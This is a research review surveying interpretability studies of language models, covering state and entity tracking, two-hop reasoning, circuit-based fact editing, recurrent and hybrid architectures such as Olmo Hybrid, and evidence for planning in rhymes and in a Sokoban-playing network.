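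Even the first model had an easier task than its accuracy suggests. The equations were in order, so each variable referred to the result just before it, and the model never had to work out which variable an equation meant. It did compute intermediate results, but its method relied on this regularity in the training data. The associative scan saves steps and still gives the right answer for every sequence within its range, whereas chaining numbers works only for sequences that happen to suit it.

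Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in much larger models when they asked for an answer without written reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable, and it did better than that on nine-step problems with no such equation. They didn't examine these models' activations. The scores are consistent with the shortcut, but a model that reasons step by step and handles reversed signs badly could also produce them.

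### What pretrained models do

Researchers found all of the mechanisms above in models they had trained on the task being studied. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) objects that the scan shows only that transformers have the machinery, not that they use it to understand language or that ordinary training produces it.

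Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this on three pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama, probes at the last word of that phrase predicted whether an object was in the named box with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for which box each object was in had less than 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% by chance. If the model applied the changes one after another, the named box's earlier contents would show up in lower layers than its final contents, but they did not.

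So the models seem to gather the relevant information from all the earlier sentences at once, when the text names a box, rather than keep a running record. Failed probes alone can't prove this, but the way the models handle removals also supports it. "Remove the jar from Box 2" adds a kind of tag to the word "jar" that makes the model less likely to name a jar later, whichever box the question is about. The standard test doesn't expose this flaw because each object occurs in only one box.

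Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict new failures. If a text says that the hat is in Box 3 and then says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly removed it from Box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and the text said to remove one, CodeLlama also removed the other in 56% of cases and Llama in 27%. Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of these failures. It repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's errors when an object was removed and later put back, probably because the model also has to get the order of events right. The finding produced a better test and a partial repair, but the repair is only a proof of concept because the researchers applied it to cases they already knew to be wrong.

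These results are consistent with the ones on permutations. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because their texts name every object that moves, which lets a model look up the relevant sentences instead of following the changes. Merrill and colleagues had already noted that the boxes task, in its original format, isn't among the hardest state-tracking problems. A model can do fairly well on it without a scan, and ordinary text may rarely require it to learn one.

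The toy tasks therefore show what transformers can do and roughly where they must fail, but not how a given pretrained model follows a story. To learn that, researchers have to study the model itself on several kinds of problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems into four levels, using variables in a program. A variable may keep its first value, take a new value, change by a fixed amount (x = x + 5), or swap values with another variable. Swapping is the hardest level and includes permutation tracking. Two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters scored about 90% on the second level and no better than guessing on the fourth, at every length. The same problem was also much harder for the models when written as a series of spreadsheet edits than in a format common in long-text tests.

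Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the problems at all four levels had the same number of variables and pattern of updates. The test records only answers, so it doesn't show why the models failed. They may have run out of layers, relied on a shortcut that stopped working, or made a mistake in their written reasoning, and each would need a different fix.

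## Architectures designed around reasoning bottlenecks

When a model fails because it has too few layers to finish a computation, developers can have it write out more steps or change its design to remove the limit. Researchers have redesigned models around two such bottlenecks. The first affects questions that need two facts in succession, and researchers found it by reading and patching activations. The second prevents some networks from tracking whether a count is odd or even, and researchers found it mainly through mathematical proofs. Comparing the two cases helps show what interpretability adds to the design of new models.

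### Two-hop questions and back-patching

"The author of *Dracula* was born in" is a two-hop question. The model has to get from *Dracula* to Bram Stoker, then from Stoker to Dublin. Stoker, the bridge entity, is needed for the answer but doesn't appear in the text. Models often get each fact right separately but fail to combine them.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues identified the reason in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). The models they studied first worked out the bridge entity, at the end of the phrase that describes it, and only then began the second lookup, in higher layers. The second lookup could fail because the parameters that link Stoker to Dublin might be in lower layers, which the computation had already passed.

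They tested this explanation with back-patching, a form of activation patching in which both runs use the same prompt. The researcher runs the question once and saves the activation from a high layer, say layer 20, where the model has already identified Stoker. On a second run, the researcher writes that activation into a low layer, say layer 5, at the same position, so that it passes through layers 6 to 20 again. In the most favourable setting, for more than half of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one back-patch produced the right answer.

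A user could not obtain that gain in accuracy, because the experimenters found successful patches by trying many pairs of layers and checking the outputs against the known correct answer. The result shows how often a model has the knowledge but can't retrieve it in time. It also suggests that letting information from high layers pass through the low layers again could remedy this.

### Why the upper layers cannot take over

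A model could avoid the problem if its upper layers did the second lookup themselves. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined why the upper layers often don't do this. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions drew on only 95% of the facts.

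The model learned to answer new questions that combined two of the familiar facts. With more training, it could also answer questions whose first fact came from the remaining 5%. When the second fact came from that 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could state the fact when asked directly.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the upper layers are trained. For a single fact such as "Stoker, birthplace", the lower layers retrieve "Dublin" from the name in the input by about layer 5, so the upper layers only need to turn the vector for "Dublin" into an output. The two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up a birthplace from an internal vector for "Stoker". Training develops that ability only for facts that appear as the second step in two-hop training questions.

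To check this, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at layer 5 to that at the last layer. The map fitted almost perfectly for single facts, so the upper layers did little more than a fixed conversion. It fitted clearly worse for two-hop questions. In another test, they trained the layers from 5 upwards further on the unfamiliar facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens. Performance on the failing questions improved substantially, as the explanation predicts.

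The extra training stage requires computation, so they also tried a looped architecture. The top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so the model applies the same four layers twice. Anything the layers learn about Stoker from the input is then available when "Stoker" appears as an intermediate result. The table gives the accuracy of looped models. A fact counts as unfamiliar if it was missing from the two-hop training questions.

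| Model and data | Only first fact unfamiliar | Only second fact unfamiliar | Both unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, facts from Wikidata | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, facts from Wikidata | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The activations also changed as expected. In the ordinary model, the layer 5 vector for a bridge entity had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the layer 1 vector for the same entity in the input, so the two were unrelated. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. Sharing parameters had pushed the model towards one format for entities, whether they appeared in the input or were inferred.

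These are small models with one loop, so the experiment covers only two hops, but larger looped models exist. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) calls looping a very popular and successful approach and cites several methods that improve reasoning by repeating layers of a trained model while it runs, without retraining. Like back-patching, these methods send later activations through earlier layers, but they are practical because they don't require knowing the right answer.

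### Editing the circuit for a chain of facts

The same gap causes problems for knowledge editing, which means changing a particular fact in a trained model without fully retraining it. An edit can change the model's answer about the fact itself but not its answers about what follows from that fact. For example, a model edited to attribute *Dracula* to someone else may name the new author when asked who wrote the book, but still say that the book's author was born in Dublin, which is Bram Stoker's birthplace.

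Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, measured this with ROME, a well-known method that rewrites the multilayer perceptron where a model appears to store a fact. After ROME edits, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL recalled the edited fact correctly 61.5% of the time, but correctly answered only 12.5% of the questions that required further steps. The researchers also found that two-hop questions use a group of components in the middle and upper layers that is inactive when the model recalls the corresponding single fact, so an editor who looks only at single facts would miss them.

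Their own method first finds the circuit, the set of connections between components that matters most for a given chain of facts. They run a prompt that asks for the end of the chain and a matching prompt about a different person, then estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference between the answers. Patching every connection separately would be slow, so they use gradients to approximate the effect of patching. In the smallest model, they keep the 4,000 highest-scoring connections. They then fine-tune only the circuit's components on the new fact.

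With this method, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) answered 50.4% of multi-step questions correctly. Ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, which uses less compute by training small added matrices, reached 24.1%. The best competing method, CaKE, reached 35.0% by fine-tuning on extra questions written to make the model use the new fact. CaKE was better at recalling the edited fact itself, scoring 71.7% against 64.9% for this method.

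A control experiment on 1,000 cases shows that the choice of circuit matters. Updating the circuit gave 67.7% on multi-step questions, compared with 39.3% for updating the whole model and 15.1% for updating the same number of randomly chosen connections. The interpretability finding clearly accounts for some of the improvement. But the method also has an advantage over plain fine-tuning because it uses a multi-step prompt to find the circuit, which gives it information in advance about the chain it will have to support.

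The lead over CaKE also shrinks as the models get larger, from 15 points on GPT-2 Large to 8 on GPT-2 XL and 3 on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Zhao and colleagues tested one edit at a time, and each edit needs its own circuit. They found that circuits for different facts overlap much more than they would by chance, so editors might be able to reuse them and save computation. They did not compare their method with putting the new fact in the prompt and letting the model write out its steps, which most developers would probably try first.

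### Parity and memories that only shrink

The second bottleneck is in linear recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. The simplest task that exposes it is parity, in which the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A person would only need to remember "odd" or "even" and switch at every 1.

Suppose the network's memory is a single number s, and each 1 in the input changes it to a·s + b. If a is between 0 and 1, each update shrinks the old contents. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and a starting value of 0, the memory goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, so after a long run of 1s, odd and even counts leave almost the same number. With a = 1 and b = 1, the memory grows without limit, and odd and even counts eventually become indistinguishable at finite precision. But with a = −1, b = 0 and a starting value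 of 1, the memory alternates between −1 and 1, and its sign shows whether the count is odd or even, however long the input is.

Both this explanation and a way around the limit came from theory rather than from looking inside trained networks. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) credits Grazzi and colleagues with showing in 2024 that linear recurrent networks whose updates have only positive eigenvalues can't solve parity. An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update scales the memory in a particular direction. Earlier in 2024, alongside their proof of Mamba's limits, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal had shown that a linear network can track permutations of five objects if its update depends on the input and mixes the entries of the memory.

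The remedy is a small change to an existing layer called Gated DeltaNet. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give the changed update as

S_t = S_{t−1} α_t (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ.

S is the memory, which is now a matrix. From each token the network computes a key k of length 1, which serves as an address, a value v to store there, and two numbers α and β between 0 and 1. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged. The term v_t k_tᵀ writes the new value at the address. α shrinks all the old contents a little, and the bracket multiplies whatever is stored at the address k by 1 − 2β without changing the other addresses.

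Without the 2, the factor would be 1 − β, which always lies between 0 and 1. For example, suppose that β = 0.995, the address holds the number 1, and nothing new is written. Ignoring α, the original layer multiplies the number by 0.005, which practically erases it. The changed layer multiplies it by −0.99, giving −0.99, and a second update brings it to 0.98. Each update flips the sign and shrinks the number by 1%, so after 100 updates it is still about 0.37, with the correct sign.

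The same operation can swap two numbers. If k points along the difference between the two entries, a memory holding 3 and 5 becomes 5 and 3 as β approaches 1. In the original layer, both entries become 4 and their order is lost. The cup game consists of swaps, so a layer that can perform them can track permutations. The update is still linear, so an associative scan can combine successive updates, which allows training on all the tokens in parallel.

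### Olmo Hybrid

Linear recurrent networks have the opposite weakness to transformers. Their fixed-size memory makes them poor at recalling particular details from a long text, which attention does well. Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore combined the two. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with the modified version of Gated DeltaNet.

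They first proved that the combination can solve problems that neither type of layer can solve alone. In one such problem, five variables point to positions in a long list of 0s and 1s. The program swaps the variables many times and then asks for the entry that one of them points to. Finding the right position requires tracking the swaps, and reading the entry requires recall. In small models trained on this task, the hybrid's accuracy stayed essentially perfect at every length tested. Removing the 2 from its update lowered accuracy to 57% at 128 swaps, where guessing gets 50%.

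The full-size model, Olmo Hybrid, was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens, and predicted web text equally well with 35% fewer. The two models have nearly the same size, data and training procedure, so this comparison is much cleaner than those behind most claims about new architectures.

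At the end of the main training run, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0% against 23.3%) but lower in coding (17.1% against 19.6%) and general question answering. A further stage of training on selected data removed those deficits. On a test of recall from texts of 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0% and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%. Part of that gain came from a different way of handling token positions. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9%.

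The results were more mixed after post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Merrill and colleagues put both models through part of the Olmo 3 procedure. One stage trains the model to reason at length before answering, and the final version answers directly.

| Test | Olmo 3, long reasoning | Hybrid, long reasoning | Olmo 3, final | Hybrid, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
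| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 | 66.2 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 55.2 | 20.4 | 10.2 |
| Omega (mathematics) | 37.8 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 19.5 |

The hybrid kept its advantage in knowledge but did worse on most of the tests that need extended reasoning, even though it was designed to remove a limit on reasoning. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training data suited Olmo 3 better. They also found that small rounding errors built up in the recurrent memory, and that scores dropped sharply unless they used certain software settings that slowed the model down. They call this part of the work preliminary, and they didn't examine whether the new architecture affects safety. The losses may well be fixable, but so far the measured benefits are in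 learning efficiency, knowledge and long texts.

### Did state tracking cause the gain?

Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why the ability to swap variables might help a model learn facts about history or chemistry. They treat language modelling as a huge collection of small tasks, some common and some rare. A network that can represent a task exactly needs only a few components and a moderate number of examples to learn it. Otherwise, it has to approximate the task with something like a large table of special cases, which takes more examples to fill. A more expressive network therefore learns more from each token, even on tasks that have nothing to do with swaps.

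They compared this theory with scaling laws, which describe how error falls as models and datasets grow:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that would remain with unlimited resources. According to the theory, greater expressiveness should lower A, B or E and leave the exponents unchanged. In models with up to about 1 billion parameters, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty. Differences in the other quantities were inconclusive. Merrill and colleagues project from the fitted curves that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

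Their own control experiment is evidence against state tracking as the cause, though. They trained hybrids with and without the 2 in the update, which allows Gated DeltaNet to flip signs, and measured the error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 with the 2 and 0.667 without it, compared with 0.682 for the transformer and 0.698 for a hybrid that used Mamba-2 layers. At other sizes, the version with the 2 sometimes did better and sometimes worse. So Gated DeltaNet beat the alternatives, but the 2 made no consistent difference.

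Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. They suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have another advantage, such as more stable training, or that even the original version can solve problems transformers can't. Another possibility is that ordinary text seldom requires this kind of tracking, as the experiments with boxes and objects suggested. The researchers didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter run without the change, so the change may still have a benefit that appears only at that scale.

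Other developers seem to have reached a similar judgement. Merrill and colleagues state that three earlier models, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, use this kind of layer without the state-tracking change. The original version lacks the ability that this change adds, so that ability can't have been why those teams adopted the layer.

Memory is a more likely reason. To generate each new token, an attention layer has to store information about all the earlier tokens it can read from. By Merrill and colleagues' figures, one full attention layer in an Olmo 3 configuration needs 512 mebibytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, and a more memory-efficient variant needs 128. One Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 mebibyte, however long the text is. Mishra and colleagues describe the mixing of attention and recurrent layers in commercial models as a compromise between efficiency and performance. This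 evidence is circumstantial, since neither group documents how the Qwen and Kimi teams made their decisions, but it fits the teams' choice to adopt the low-memory layer without the two extra capabilities recommended for it on theoretical grounds.

### The case for recurrence across tokens

Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw heavily on interpretability to argue for a more radical change. They start from the depth limit on step-by-step tracking, where each update moves the record up a layer. They stress that the record can become hard to use well before the layers run out, because lower layers at later positions can't read it.

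They cite Biran and colleagues on two-hop questions, Li and colleagues on permutations, and Lepori and colleagues (2025) on words with two meanings. In one example, a man takes the day off, packs his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". A model asked about his footwear assumes a river bank, but when asked next whether he is likely to find a cash machine there, it says yes. Lepori and colleagues found that the word's representation was ambiguous in the lower layers of Gemma-2-9B and settled on the river meaning only in the higher ones. When the model processes the later question, its lower layers can't use that conclusion and rely instead on the common association between banks and cash machines.

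A chain of thought can carry the conclusion back to the lower layers, but Mozer and colleagues regard this as a poor solution for inferences that people make automatically. Someone reading a novel doesn't have to keep repeating how two characters are related. Writing out these inferences also takes time and uses up space in the model's context window.

Looping a model's layers helps with two-hop questions but does not let the model track state over an unlimited length. A 12-layer model that runs its layers three times has the equivalent of 36 layers, but all positions still move up through them together. Each new state must therefore be computed in a higher layer than the last, and the layers eventually run out. Unlimited tracking requires the result at one token to feed into the processing of the next, either from a high layer back to a low one or within the same layer. Gated DeltaNet does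 this within a layer, while other designs feed back the result of the whole stack. Some run several internal steps before reading the next token.

The evidence for this argument varies in strength. The upward movement follows from a transformer's architecture, so it doesn't need experimental proof. Interpretability studies of two-hop questions and ambiguous words add evidence that it causes errors in real models. The permutation study is weaker support, because its models avoided step-by-step updates by combining permutations in pairs and were nearly perfect at the lengths they trained on. Mozer and colleagues accept that transformers often find such alternatives and can also look back at the text instead of keeping a record. Their paper argues for recurrence but reports no experiments of its own.

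Mozer and colleagues also concede the main drawback, which is that if each update can be any function of the previous state, the computer must finish one token before it starts the next, even during training. Transformers owe much of their success to avoiding this sequential processing. The modified Gated DeltaNet also avoids it, but only because its update is linear, which restricts the kinds of record it can keep. Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence at a late stage.

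### Two recurrent designs and what they cost

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested feedback of this kind in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*. Their model recurs from token to token and, despite the name, does not have to repeat its layers. It divides eight layers between an encoder, which reads all the known tokens in parallel, and a decoder, which processes them one at a time. At each token, the decoder receives the encoder's output and its own final output from the previous token. The chain of computation therefore grows with the length of the text, although every token passes through the same number of layers.

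The models trained on sequences of 32 operations on five objects, where each operation either swaps two objects or does nothing. On sequences of 256 operations, the version with four encoder and four decoder layers gave the correct final order 97% of the time. An ordinary eight-layer transformer managed less than 1%, about as good as guessing among the 120 possible orders. On parity, the best versions trained on at most 40 bits and were perfect on 256, while the transformer scored about 50%. Removing the feedback reduced accuracy on both tasks to chance.

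It did not help on every task. When each operation could be any of the 120 permutations instead of a single swap, every model stayed close to chance. All the models did about equally poorly on 32-digit addition. The results cover only artificial tasks and models with 26 to 29 million parameters, so they provide no evidence about language.

Feedback already slowed training noticeably at this size. Zhang and colleagues tried updating the feedback once every four tokens, so that the decoder could process four at a time. Training steps then ran 2.3 times as fast, compared with more than four times as fast without any feedback. The more a task depends on the order of events, the more often the model needs feedback. With the less frequent updates, it still reached 99% accuracy on parity with 64 bits, but its accuracy at tracking permutations over 64 operations fell from 100% to 20%.

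Mishra and colleagues take a different approach with M²RNN, a layer that applies a non-linear function to its memory at every token. The non-linearity allows a wider range of updates, but it prevents the computer from combining successive updates in pairs, so training has to proceed token by token. The researchers argue that earlier non-linear networks predicted language badly because of their small memories rather than the non-linearity, so they give M²RNN a matrix for a memory, as in Gated DeltaNet.

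The M²RNN layer tracked permutations of three objects perfectly, even at sequence lengths it had not trained on. In language models with 7 billion parameters, only some of them active for each token, hybrids with M²RNN layers had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than equivalent Gated DeltaNet hybrids and needed a third as much recurrent memory. The most practical result came from replacing a single recurrent layer in an existing hybrid with an M²RNN layer, which gave similar gains in accuracy with little effect on training speed. If that holds for larger models, developers could add some non-linear recurrence and still train most of the network in parallel. These results don't show that better state tracking caused the gains, and tracking three objects is an easier test than tracking five.

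### Credit for the two bottlenecks

The work on two-hop questions passes the use test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose their loop based on what they had found in the upper layers, and Zhao and colleagues' method uses the circuits they identified to select which parameters to change. Both teams studied activations to improve performance, so by the earlier definition these are intended gains that borrow interpretability's methods, and are only partly spillover.

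For parity, the designers also used knowledge about the bottleneck, but it came from complexity theory. The proofs show which factor has to become negative, so Merrill and colleagues made that change. The Recurrent Looped Transformer likewise starts from the proof about five objects, and it cites no work on the activations of trained models. Because this theory aims to explain AI systems, its results could count as spillover in a broad sense, but not as spillover from mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability has a smaller role in the hybrids. Merrill and colleagues cite its evidence that in-context recall matters for language as one reason for keeping some attention layers.

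Interpretability deserves less credit for loops than the account of the two-hop problem might suggest, because developers already had the designs. Universal Transformers, which repeat the same layers, appeared in 2018, six years before *Hopping Too Late*, and a transformer that feeds high-layer information back to later tokens followed in 2020. The two-hop studies gave developers a reason to expect such designs to help and a way to check why they do. Theory is more likely to have sped up the arrival of the sign-flipping update. DeltaNet had existed since 2021 with factors that could only shrink the memory, and the change followed directly from asking what such a memory could not do.

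Neither case compares very well with ordinary methods. A model can answer many two-hop questions by writing down the bridge entity, but the experiments with loops and circuits did not include this method as a baseline. Circuit-based editing did beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, though on old and fairly small models. Olmo Hybrid beat a closely matched transformer, but the control experiment showed that the gain came from Gated DeltaNet as a whole and almost none of it from the state-tracking change.

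A layer can be adopted without the idea that was supposed to justify it. Gated DeltaNet and its relatives are in models that people use, including the Qwen and Kimi releases, but of the four models that Merrill and colleagues compare on this point, only their own Olmo Hybrid includes the sign-flipping update. Many research groups have studied loops, but the evidence that they fix two-hop reasoning still comes from models with eight layers.

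## What is known of planning, and what it can be used for

Planning concerns words a model has yet to write or moves it has yet to make, whereas state tracking and two-hop questions depend on text it has already read. Researchers use the term for several abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. A model may represent a future word in advance, such as the rhyme that will end a line it has not yet started. It may search among possible moves and compare where they lead. Or it may pursue a goal through a long task, such as repairing a large program over several hours. The experiments described here found that some language models represent future words in advance, and that a small network trained to play a puzzle game does something close to search. None of the experiments examined how a model pursues a goal through a long task.

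### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model had planned the rhyme or chosen it only when it reached the last word, the researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

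When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) treat this as evidence that the planned word had shaped the rest of the line. In a further test on 25 poems, the original researchers added features for a word they chose, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

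Jacopin (2026) points out the limits of this result in *Planning or Improvisation?*. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Neither Claude nor the transcoder is public, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked the whole experiment.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But the model would write "is" next either way, so the representation does not meet the second condition.

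The researchers applied both conditions to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, but did so less reliably when the researchers switched off its features for the coming noun. Those features worked largely through other features that promote the right article. When the researchers blocked this indirect route, changing the noun features made much less difference. The largest model therefore planned in the strict sense here, but only one word ahead.

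### How far ahead language models plan

Rhymes test planning over a longer distance. Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from one rhyme towards another by adding a steering vector at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model.

That alone doesn't demonstrate a plan, because the model may behave as if the first line had ended in a different word and choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. Even a reader who has never seen the first line can guess that "Soaring above bathed in a golden" ends in "light". In every model, the lines led to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines did so about as often as ordinary ones. Maar and colleagues conclude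 that implicit planning is universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. Steering made their larger Qwen-3 models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But steering didn't seem to make the words before the rhyme suit it any better. When the researchers pushed a model towards the new rhyme, the model produced it equally often after its original wording and after the wording it had written under steering.

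The two results are compatible if models plan the closing phrase but not the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 starts the second line with little planning and retrieves the rhyming sound from the first line as the end approaches. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads that mostly influence words late in the line. A model that selects "light" just before writing "in a golden" would probably pass the fill-in test, and it would have planned three or four words ahead.

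Claude appeared to choose its rhyme earlier, at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether 14 open models do the same in *Where's the Plan?*. They trained probes to predict the eventual rhyme word from the activation at the line break. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. They then patched in activations from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer.

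| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In its lower layers, the rhyme word controlled the second line, and at around layer 30 that control passed to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. Patching only the route through those heads switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when the whole activation was replaced at the best single layer. These rates are imprecise because they come from five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is very large. In those models, the rhyme could be read from the activations at the line break, but it had almost no effect on the second line from there.

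Jacopin tested four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no plan at the line break in any of them. Steering there had a strong but brief effect. In one set of 720 lines, the added word became the first word of the line 703 times and left the rhyme unchanged. These experiments used features that promote a particular word, which could be the wrong kind for detecting a plan. So Jacopin also patched the entire activation at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that were identical up to that point except for one rhyme word. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance.

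Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. A model that doesn't use the line break could still be planning, since it can keep attending to the rhyme word itself and begin preparing for the rhyme at any point in the line.

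### Search in networks that play games

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator for trying out moves. The network uses a recurrent design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, and it runs its layers three times before each move.

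Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes on the activations for each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had done much of the calculation itself. The predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

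The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sometimes the network first plans an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. This looks like search, but that is an interpretation of selected examples, and the researchers describe it as qualitative.

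They tested the effect on behaviour much more thoroughly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. Then they added the probes' vectors to the activations, marking squares on the short route as "never" and pointing the first step towards the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. In the top layer, interventions succeeded in 98.8% of attempts for the player's path and 80.6% for a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. In the lowest layer, the rate for boxes was only 56.2%, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

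Jenner and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that a chess-playing network looks ahead, meaning that a future move influences its present one. Searching also requires a network to consider alternatives. Bush and colleagues distinguish the chess study from their own because it did not examine a wider capacity to plan.

### Training a model to represent what comes later

Ordinary pretraining may give a language model little reason to plan. The model predicts the next token, and the training text then supplies the correct one regardless, a procedure called teacher forcing. If the model wrongly expects "a" before "accountant", the text provides "an" and the mistake has no further consequences. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model on its own output, as reinforcement learning often does, would put more pressure on it to plan, because it would have to continue from its own mistakes.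 They take the point about teacher forcing from Bachmann and Nagarajan's 2024 critique of next-token prediction.

Several training objectives are meant to make models represent more of the future. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several upcoming tokens at each position. Belief-state objectives encourage it to form a compact summary of whatever in the text so far matters for what follows, and next-latent objectives train it to predict its own next internal state. A model trained in these ways might well plan better, and these objectives can easily be seen as applications of the rhyme studies.

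The history gives little support for that view. Gloeckle and colleagues published their work on multi-token prediction in 2024, a year before the Anthropic study, so the study can't have prompted it. The belief-state method dates from 2025, but Mozer and colleagues discuss it and related objectives as ways to make an ordinary transformer approximate state tracking, and don't trace them to findings about planning. They reproduce a diagram from the Anthropic study in their case for recurrence, but only to illustrate information moving up through the layers. There is no proof that these objectives drew on interpretability, so they don't pass the use test.

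Hanna and Ameisen's experiments did improve a model's choice of article. In sentences where the model had failed to write "an", they multiplied its features for the coming noun by five, and it chose the right article much more often. Boosting random features didn't help. However, they had used the correct noun to pick out the features, and anyone who knows the noun can already choose the article. The intervention shows that smaller models have parts of a planning mechanism that they don't use reliably. To turn this into a capability gain, developers would need to strengthen the mechanism without knowing the noun, and show that doing so works better than further training.

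### Extra computation before acting

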